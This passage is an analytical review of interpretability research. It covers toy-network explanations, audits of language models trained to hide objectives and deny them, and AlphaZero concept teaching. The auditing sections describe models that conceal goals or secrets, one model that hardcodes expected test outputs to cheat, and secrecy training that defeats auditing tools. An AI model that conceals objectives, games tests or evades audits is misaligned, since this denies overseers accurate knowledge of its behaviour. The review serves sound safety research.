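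*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then studied the same setting and argued that both explanations left out structure in the networks and did not fully account for their behaviour. It proposed that rigorous knowledge of how a network works should yield a guarantee about its performance. This is a demanding test, because an explanation that is only roughly right is unlikely to yield one.

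### Many explanations of one network

These disputes are mostly about which explanation is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, on XOR. XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so it is the same as addition modulo 2. More than one algorithm computes it. For example, "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

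The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways without contradicting the activations, for a total of 45,543 readings. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by intervening on the activations and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

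As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The problem is probably less severe for richer tasks than these counts suggest. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there are few cases that could rule out an explanation. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, although it stopped falling after four functions. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

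The circuit count also includes any circuit that can perform the task alone, whether or not the full network relies on it. Nanda and colleagues used a stricter test. When they removed the ten wave directions from the neurons' activations, the loss became worse than that of random guessing, so the network had no other good way to compute the answer. An explanation based on entirely different frequencies is therefore very unlikely. However, the test does not show how the network combines its inputs within the frequencies it uses, which is what the dispute over the Clock is about.

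Méloux and colleagues consider whether having many explanations matters. If people want an explanation only to predict or control a network, any of them may do. But two explanations that agree on every test so far can still lead to different predictions about an untried edit. In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

### Four ways to generalise

An explanation of one network might also hold for new inputs to that network, new training runs of the same design, new models or new tasks. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

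*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels: what correlates with what, what changes when someone intervenes, and what would have happened on a particular input if something inside the model had been different. Evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher one. The waves in the network's activations are evidence of a correlation. An ablation shows an intervention's average effect on the inputs tested, but not that the ablated part is the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to a different setting. To show that it will carry over, researchers need to know which causal relationships stay the same in the new setting.

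Modular addition does well on some of the four kinds of generalisation and poorly on others:

| Generalising to | Evidence needed | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Interventions on inputs that were not used to find the explanation | Strong, since researchers can test every possible sum |
| New training runs | The same analysis, including interventions, from new random starting weights | Good for the original design |
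| New models | The same analysis on other designs, with rival algorithms included | Mixed: the waves recur, but the way of combining them is disputed |
| New tasks | A fresh analysis of each task, or a tested reason to expect the same structure | Weak |

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design and repeated the analysis. All four used waves, but at three or four frequencies that differed from run to run. The broad claim that the networks use waves therefore held up, but a specific claim such as "the network uses frequency 14" would have failed. They also changed the prime, the amount of training data and the number of layers. They report that every network that was trained with their usual method and learned to generalise used some version of the algorithm. The fit was worse for some networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training,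 and the waves explained as little as 71% of the variation in those networks' scores.

The waves also appear in quite different designs. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a small set of frequencies in networks that read their inputs one at a time. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that other modular operations are harder to analyze exactly, and that a measure that tracks learning well for addition has to be replaced for multiplication. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), which studies sums of more than two numbers, cautions that it is still difficult to fully understand how transformers and large language models do modular addition.

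Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", so some of these cases may be loose wording rather than bad science.

### What toy models are good for

A toy demonstration can still settle a question about what is possible. Researchers could replace most of a network's neurons with short formulas and barely affect its performance, which shows that training doesn't always produce a network people can't understand. But a single example is little evidence of how common such networks are. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks.

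Toy models are also good at producing counterexamples. The XOR networks show that more than one explanation of the same network can pass the usual tests perfectly. Large models may differ, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

Researchers can also use small networks to test their methods. Zhong and colleagues note that mathematical tasks make useful benchmarks because people understand the tasks well. But understanding addition does not tell researchers how a network adds, as the dispute over the Clock shows. Researchers can be more certain of the right answer if they build in the structure themselves, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their 3,200 artificial features, or as others do with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden property. A method that misses structure its testers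 put there is hard to trust elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence than failure, especially in a streetlight demonstration, where researchers chose the problem because the method already worked on it.

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can also test general claims on many of them. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus would roughly double the number of frequencies. They then trained networks on a wide range of prime and composite moduli and found that the counts closely fitted a logarithmic curve. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses experiments and mathematical analysis of two-layer networks to explain why training produces the waves. This kind of explanation could help researchers predict which other networks will learn them.

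## Finding hidden behaviour in models trained to have it

Researchers can plant structure in full-sized chatbots as well as in small networks. For example, they train a model to flatter its users or guard a secret word, train it to deny this when asked, and then ask an auditor to find the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can use a model organism of this kind to check the auditor's guess and to compare fairly an auditor who only talks to the model with one who reads its activations. The task also fits Marks's principle for choosing tasks, because an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't collect examples of it to train on.

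### The hidden-objective audit

The best-known test of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a language model the objective of pleasing its reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

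It is unclear how much of this success the teams owed to sparse autoencoders. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the teams identified the objective by inspecting active features, but they also describe autoencoders as one of several techniques in the audit. The audit paper introduced a black-box technique called user persona sampling, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Messages written this way may contain information that the model has learned not to disclose as the assistant.

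When a team uses several tools, its success doesn't show how much each one helped. A team that used autoencoders might have found the same answer without them, by questioning the model or, if it had the training data, by searching that data. To measure how much the autoencoders helped, researchers would need to compare similar teams with and without them. Four teams are too few for that, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. The audit is therefore good evidence that skilled people with a mix of tools can uncover a hidden objective, but weak evidence about any one tool. Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which don't remember earlier runs, so the same test can be repeated with different tools.

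### Secrets that a model denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

- **Taboo.** The model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- **User gender.** The model gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.
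- **Side constraint.** The prompt contains an extra instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model obeys the instruction, for instance by replying in Polish, without revealing it.

The auditor, a smaller language model, saw one exchange with the secret-keeper and the output of one technique, then guessed the secret. The white-box techniques included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words the model would most likely produce if it stopped there. The strongest black-box techniques used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. User persona sampling with a prefilled opening works the same way.

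In ordinary conversations, the white-box techniques helped the auditor in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original model, which had never learned the secrets. These readings generally did not help the auditor, or even misled it. The one exception was the side constraint, where the original model could already decode some Base64. The control is good evidence that the readings from the trained models contained information about the secrets.

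The black-box techniques still performed best when the prompts pressed the model for its secret. Prefilling and user persona sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and the side constraint. On those two tasks, white-box techniques also beat the baseline of reading only the exchange, but by a smaller margin. Hardly anything worked on Taboo, although prefilling did notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English word.

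Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box techniques did worse than prefilling because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of the secret. Prefilling forces the model to retrieve it.

In an earlier draft, the white-box techniques looked much better on Taboo. At that point, the training data for the Taboo and gender models contained only material related to the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it even in unrelated conversations. When the researchers kept the same secrets but added ten times as much ordinary chat to the training data, the unrealistically good results disappeared.

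### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately varied the training method. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constantly flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour using either transcripts in which the assistant shows it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trains the model to imitate answers that keep the behaviour hidden, and the stronger one also penalises confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

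The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target and receives at most one kind of extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if a judge finds any of them correct. Sixteen runs on each model make 896 attempts per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0 |
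| User persona sampling, scaffolded | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3 |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format. When a technique is "scaffolded", a second language model writes a varied batch of prompts for it and returns all the answers to the agent. The scaffolding was decisive because the agents seldom used the tools well without it. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

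The value of the white-box tools depended on how the target had learned its behaviour:

| Training of the target | Average gain from five white-box tools (points) | Black-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, milder secrecy training | +6.7 | 86.6% with scaffolded text completion |
| Documents, stronger secrecy training | −3.5 | 82.6% with scaffolded text completion |
| Transcripts, milder secrecy training | less than 1 either way | modest gains |
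| Transcripts, stronger secrecy training | −3.8 | no tool of either kind gained more than 2.1 points |

If Sheshadri and colleagues had tested only the first kind of model, they could have reported that white-box tools help. But on the last kind, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone. Scaffolded text completion also worked partly because of how the models were trained, since a model trained on documents is likely to reveal what it learned when it writes a document.

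Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but they helped with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with autoencoder features, which pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, another white-box tool, and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the white-box tools helped there, but with scaffolded user persona sampling the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The model wrote messages as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up.

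A tool can also score poorly because the agent misinterprets its evidence. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of such problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool provides relevant evidence but the agent does not turn it into the right hypothesis. Their comparison measures what a tool adds for this particular agent, and a more capable agent might get more out of the same features.

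*Pando* objects that AuditBench gave its methods unequal inputs. This matters more for the scaffolded tools than for Petri, which did worse here than chat alone. The scaffolded tools can generate new prompts based on a hint from the agent, while the logit lens, the oracles and the autoencoders read activations from a fixed set of generic prompts. Some of the black-box tools' advantage may therefore come from better prompts.

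### Activations turned into text

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked which words came before or after the activations. To put an activation v into a question, they reserve a place for it and add it to the oracle's own activation h at that place, rescaled to the same length:

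new activation = h + |h| × v / |v|

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 20) points along the second axis, so the oracle receives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Rescaling the activation to the length of h prevents a very long activation from dominating the sum.

On the secret-keeping models, the oracle was right about the side constraint 59% of the time and about the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 52% and 4% for the best earlier white-box methods. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. The exception was presumably the side constraint, where prefilling had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

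However, an oracle's fluent answer may reveal nothing about the other model's thinking. Activations contain much information about the words the model has just read, so an oracle can reconstruct those words and answer from them, which researchers call text inversion. The oracle is also a language model, so it can draw on its own knowledge. The natural baseline is to give a language model the same text and question without any activations.

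Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this baseline against two earlier methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations, much as activation oracles do, while Patchscopes inserts activations into a model without this training. The test consisted of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to show that such methods work, such as which currency a country uses. These are the average shares of correct answers:

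| Model | Latent Interpretation Tuning | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no overall advantage on these questions, so a high score on them is no evidence that a method reveals what is happening inside a model. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. This approach got 82% of the currency questions right, against 79% for Latent Interpretation Tuning, and 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, against 84%.

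To make a test that text alone could not solve, they taught the target model facts about fictitious people, such as their countries and favourite foods. In the first version, the facts matched what each person's name would suggest. In the second, they shuffled the facts between people, and in the third, both the people and the facts were pure fantasy. On the question about countries, Latent Interpretation Tuning scored 72% in the first version, 3% in the second and 0% in the third. The target had learned the fantasy facts, so the method failed to extract information that the model contained. Its correct answers in the first version had mostly been guesses based on names.

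Then they reversed the arrangement and taught the fantasy facts to the model that answers the questions, but not to the target. A faithful translation of the target would have contained none of these facts, but the model still gave the "right" answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing may explain the lowest of these scores but hardly the highest. The model was reporting facts from its own training as if they came from the target.

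The secret-keeping tests are less open to this objection. Karvonen and colleagues train each oracle on the original model, which never learned the Taboo word or the user's gender, and neither appears in the prompt, so a correct answer must come from the activations. (The side constraint is a weaker case because the prompt contains the instruction in encoded form.) These tests show that broadly trained oracles can read information that isn't in the text, at least in models fine-tuned to contain it.

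Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the oracles on models that had not been trained to hide anything. In one experiment, they gave a model problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, forced it to write the same neutral words in both cases, and gave the oracle the activations on those words. The oracle answered that information was missing in 59% of the complete problems and 57% of the incomplete ones, and its answer was the same for 53 of 54 matched pairs. If the activations on those words differed in a readable way, an oracle that read them should have distinguished the two cases. A probe trained on the same activations could have checked whether they did.

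The researchers did train a probe on another task, detecting when a model had changed its answer to please the user. The probe had an AUC of 0.77 and the oracle at best 0.60, although they tested the probe on its own training examples, which inflates its score. The oracle did better at choosing between four explanations for why a model had changed course in its reasoning. It got 66% right, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text of the same tokens. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.

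In a related experiment, researchers edited a model's earlier reasoning so that it would change course for a different reason, without changing the words the oracle examined. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in eight of 15 cases. In all eight, it restated a keyword that came just before those words, which is what text inversion would produce.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think some of these tests underrated the oracles. On a similar sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its AUC was 0.83. It tended to answer "no" to everything, but to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was right. Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, so this may not explain their result, unless they computed the AUC from the final answers instead of the probabilities.

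The oracle also did better with more activations. When it had to explain why a model was about to change course, it scored 1.26 out of 5 from a single activation and 2.10 from the activations for the last 50 tokens. The second score is still poor, but it is higher than that of a language model that had read the full text, which is the right baseline. Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, mainly by writing questions that are hard to answer from the preceding text. But they say that in many settings a person could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

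Controls for text inversion are becoming more common. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes a test in which models with different hidden concepts all process the same user prompt and the same neutral reply, so an oracle can't get the concept from the wording. Such a control can show that an oracle reads activations, but not that it is a better choice than questioning the model. A commenter on *I sort of think of activation oracles as “chain of thought monitoring, but for activations”* pointed out that crude prefilling mostly does better in auditing tests, so the oracles' defenders have to rely on conceptual arguments.

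### The Model Organism Lottery

Most evidence for white-box auditing comes from models that researchers fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much auditing scores depend on the fine-tuning. They planted three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up. They used two open models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI and Gemma 3 from Google.

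The researchers used seven training methods. Six fine-tuned a finished model on transcripts, on documents, or on pairs of answers where it should learn to prefer one (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), using each kind of data both alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, "integrated DPO", the researchers added the behaviour to the data for one stage of the model's original training and reran that stage, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise by accident.

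Combining three behaviours, two base models and seven methods gives 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the cake models with the training data in a different order, and five use regenerated data for the submarine behaviour, bringing the total to 61. The researchers also trained 96 "students", each learning a behaviour from the outputs of a teacher model built on the other architecture. Most of the teachers were organisms from the main set, and the rest were ordinary models instructed to show the behaviour.

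A stronger behaviour might be easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues tried to hold its strength equal. They gave each model 435 prompts on the relevant subject and had a language model judge how often the behaviour appeared. Then they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the variants of each behaviour agreed. These are the resulting rates for the OLMo models:

| Behaviour | Before training (%) | Trained variants (%) |
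|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2 | 23.4–30.6 |
| Italian food | 3.0 | 9.2–14.5 |
| Submarines | 20.7 | 74.9–80.5 |

The Italian food variants are less closely matched than they look, since the strongest shows the behaviour about 1.6 times as often as the weakest. But the integrated variant, at 11.5%, is in the middle of that range, so a weak behaviour can't explain why it was hard to detect. On unrelated prompts, the trained models in the main comparison showed the behaviour only 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also used a language model to check ordinary outputs for anything odd. They found little except in the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, which they left out of the main comparison along with the matching Gemma models.

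They then applied four white-box techniques: activation oracles, the logit lens, a variant called the Jacobian lens that corrects for differences between layers, and steering. For the main results, each technique used the difference between the organism's activations and those of a model without the behaviour. In the steering test, they added the average difference back in to exaggerate whatever training had changed, and an investigator that did not know the behaviour tried to guess it from the exaggerated outputs. Here is how often activation oracles led such an investigator to the behaviour:

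| Type of model | Success with activation oracles (%) |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1 |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9 |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Organisms trained with integrated DPO | 10.8 |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned with DPO | 6.0 |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8 |

A researcher who used integrated DPO would conclude that oracles find about one hidden behaviour in ten, while one who averaged over all seven methods would put it at four in ten. Distillation made detection harder for every behaviour on both architectures, by 5 to 55 points depending on the teacher.

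Models trained with integrated DPO and student models were generally hard to interpret, but few other patterns held across the set. A training method that made the behaviour easy to find in one family of models might make it hard to find in another. The methods ranked similarly on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, but not for the cake facts. Adding unrelated data, which had reliably hidden behaviours in earlier work, lowered the oracles' success substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Regenerating the submarine data made the models harder to interpret, even though the behaviour and training method stayed the same.

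Random variation in training probably doesn't explain these results, because changing the order of the data made little difference. However, the researchers only had the resources to check this for the cake facts, which were hard to detect anyway.

One plausible explanation is that the techniques partly detect the training data's unnatural style. A student learns only from its teacher's ordinary-looking answers, so it may pick up the behaviour without the style. Jakkli and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since an oracle detected a very weak steering vector for pirates before the text showed any sign of them. If a technique relies on such traces, its score will depend on how unusual the dataset is for a given base model, and there is no reason to expect the same ranking everywhere. Szablewski and colleagues did not identify which features of the data were responsible, so this is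 still a guess.

A technique's score on a single organism is therefore one draw from a wide range of possible scores. Repeating the test on that organism would measure the score more precisely but wouldn't show how the technique does on other organisms. Two techniques tested on different organisms can hardly be compared. AuditBench has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours but only four combinations of training methods, and the benefit of white-box tools varied between them. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each technique on several training methods and base models, including distilled students, and reporting how strongly each variant shows the behaviour.

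The study is limited by its small models (a billion parameters), its benign behaviours, and its use of integrated DPO, which changes only one stage of training. Its black-box check used a simple investigator rather than scaffolded tools like AuditBench's, so the low white-box scores don't show that black-box methods would have done better on the same models.

### What a known answer leaves out

An auditor in these tests knows that there is something to find. Cywiński and colleagues even told their auditor what kind of secret to look for. In AuditBench, all 56 models have a planted behaviour, and an auditor isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A tool that produces many false suspicions can score well under these rules but would waste a lot of time on a model with no hidden behaviour. Honesty steering, for example, often made models admit to misconduct they had not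 been trained to commit, which the agents then investigated. Adding some ordinary models to the test and penalising false accusations would make the scores more useful.

Real audits may also lack a clean model, meaning one without the hidden behaviour, which the strongest white-box results depend on. Szablewski and colleagues found that their techniques generally did better when they could compare an organism with such a model. A developer can often keep one from before the final stage of training, but some behaviours emerge during the first stage, when the model learns from general text, so there may be no clean version to keep.

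The LessWrong post *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe...* reports that activation oracles rarely identified the Italian-food or submarine behaviour when they were trained from models that already had it.

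## Teaching chess grandmasters concepts found in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and strong human players do not. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Unlike the hidden behaviours in model organisms, these ideas were not planted by researchers. The researchers tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, who then solved more puzzles than before. A revised version of the paper appeared in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

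Stephen Casper, who has often criticised interpretability research for its lack of practical results, wrote in October 2024 that this study was perhaps the most impressive interpretability research to date, and placed it low in the fourth of his five tiers of rigour. He was impressed that it did something useful that might have been hard to do another way. The study did not include the comparison needed to show whether it would have been.

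### From search to puzzles

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program then uses these suggestions to explore sequences of moves and replies, called lines, and picks the most promising one. For any position, the researchers therefore have the line AlphaZero chose, several it rejected, and the network's activations at every step of each line.

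They define a concept as a direction v in these activations that could account for the preference. At every step t, the activations on the preferred line (z⁺) should point further along v than those on the rejected line (z⁻):

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Suppose the network has three neurons and the lines are two steps long. The preferred line gives [0.9, 0.2, 0.4] and then [0.9, 0.3, 0.7], while the rejected line gives [0.9, 0.5, 0.1] and then [0.9, 0.1, 0.2]. Neuron 1 is the same throughout, and neuron 2 is lower on the preferred line at the first step but higher at the second. Only neuron 3 is higher on the preferred line at both steps, so v = [0, 0, 1] works. When many directions work, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most of them at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the inequality.

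Schut and colleagues took starting positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept the positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. (Elo is the standard chess rating scale, and a player with a 75-point advantage should win about 61% of the points.) Such a disagreement suggests that the stronger version learned something late in training, and ideas learned late are more likely to be advanced.

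A grandmaster can't study a list of numbers, so the researchers looked for other positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's line from a weaker one. These "prototypes" became the puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

### Teachable and new

The researchers first tested each concept by trying to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained this student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student to imitate AlphaZero on random positions from its games, because a weak player can learn something by imitating a strong one on almost any position.

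The student that trained on prototypes improved clearly more than the one that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on unseen ones as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training. It also did better than the other student on random positions. The student therefore learned something from the prototypes beyond the individual concept, perhaps because they were more instructive than the average position.

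To decide whether a concept was new, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions in the activations. In one late layer they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, which suggested that some directions appear only in AlphaZero's play. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set of games. For example, suppose a concept is the vector (0.6, 0.8) and only one direction from each set is used. If the direction from the human games is (1, 0), the part left over has a length of 0.8. If the direction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the part left over has a length of 0.6, so AlphaZero's direction describes the concept better. The researchers repeated this with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if the directions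 from AlphaZero's games described it better every time.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived. The teachability filter has better evidence behind it. A concept can pass the novelty test because its positions are rare in human games, even if a grandmaster would grasp the idea at once. Schut and colleagues expect a new concept to be closely related to known ones, and their method gives no description in words to compare with a chess book.

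### What the grandmasters did

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, different from those of the others, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. They solved 12 or 16 puzzles without help.
2. They studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

According to the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one hour for the second and two hours for the third. A correct move counted as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

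In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing square. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking a Black pawn to advance and attack it, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the Black king's position, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this puzzle's concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

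The journal version gives these scores (the percentages and totals are calculated from its counts):

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 (0%) | 5/12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4/12 (33%) | 7/12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3/12 (25%) | 5/12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6/16 (38%) | 7/15 (47%) | 9 |
| All | 13/52 (25%) | 24/51 (47%) | 22 |

The published gain of 6 points for grandmaster 4 fits the preprint's final score of 44% (7 out of 16). Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

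Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is too small to be the ordinary one across the 13 concepts. The least spread-out results that fit the published counts are a gain of 2 on five concepts, a gain of 1 on three, no change on three and a loss of 1 on two. Even these give a standard error of 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

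That would still be statistically significant. If the lesson had no effect and every answer were independent, luck would produce an overall difference of 22 points or more, in either direction, about 2% of the time. But much of the gain comes from grandmaster 1. Without that player, the gain is 16 points, and luck would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. So the players probably did improve, but how much is very uncertain.

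### The missing comparison

An improvement after a lesson doesn't show which part of the lesson helped. Schut and colleagues compare each grandmaster's performance only with their own performance before the lesson, and report no group that studied anything else. They included a comparison with random positions for the student network because any lesson might help, and the same reasoning applies to grandmasters.

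The grandmasters never saw the concepts themselves, only positions and AlphaZero's lines, without labels or explanations. Anyone with access to AlphaZero could have produced this material without looking at its activations. Interpretability contributed the choice and grouping of the positions. It is therefore particularly important to compare these positions with others chosen by a simpler method, because only that comparison would show whether interpretability helped.

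There are at least two ways the players could have improved without learning the concepts. One is that they learned what kind of answer the puzzles required. Suppose a player sees three plausible moves in every puzzle, the correct move is always among them, and the most natural one is correct 25% of the time. A player who always chooses the natural move scores 25%. After seeing a dozen solutions, the player notices that the natural move is usually wrong and picks at random between the other two, which raises the expected score to 75% / 2 = 37.5%. This gain of 12.5 percentage points, made without learning any particular concept, is more than half of the gain in the study.

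Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, which they call priming, and argue that top players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. The preprint's scoring rule also helps, since a lucky guess with the wrong reasoning earned nothing. Still, a strong player who knows that a surprising move is coming can search for it and then work out why it is good. Grandmaster 1's rise from 0 to 5 might be expected equally from a player who misjudged the puzzles at first or from one who learned three new concepts.

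The other possibility is that the players learned from AlphaZero's play in general. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a set of course notes, summarises work by Minkyu Shin and colleagues on 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and they began to play more moves that had never appeared in professional games. No one had extracted concepts from the program for them. This doesn't prove that AlphaGo caused the improvement, and years of exposure are very different from an hour's lesson. But it makes it harder to assume that ordinary examples of AlphaZero's play would have taught the grandmasters nothing. (The same notes describe the chess study as "controlled", which is true of the student network but not of the people.)

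The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new". These comments are better evidence of novelty than the comparison of directions, but they aren't conclusive either, because the grandmasters might have said the same of surprising moves that the researchers had picked without using concept vectors.

Because the human study had no control group, its results support only the claim that four exceptional players agreed with AlphaZero more often on new, similar positions after studying its solutions. The best evidence that the extracted concepts made the difference comes from the student network experiment, which had a comparison. It is unclear how far that result applies to people, since a grandmaster brings far more existing knowledge to a puzzle and learns from a dozen examples in a different way. Schut and colleagues call the human study a proof of concept and say that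 a larger one is needed.

### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would randomly divide grandmasters into two groups. One would study prototypes of a few concepts, as before. The other would study positions from AlphaZero's games where the same two versions disagreed, chosen without concept vectors. These control positions should be about as difficult and surprising as the prototypes, because a control group given dull puzzles would be too easy to beat. Both groups would see AlphaZero's lines for the same amount of time and then solve the same unseen prototypes, and the people marking the answers would not know who had studied what.

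The number of players depends on how much the control group would improve. Let p₁ be its final score and p₂ the concept group's. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about this many answers:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the concept group scores 47%, as in the original study, and each player solves 12 puzzles in the final test, the requirements are:

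| Control group's final score | Answers per group | Players per group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no improvement) | 71 | 6 |
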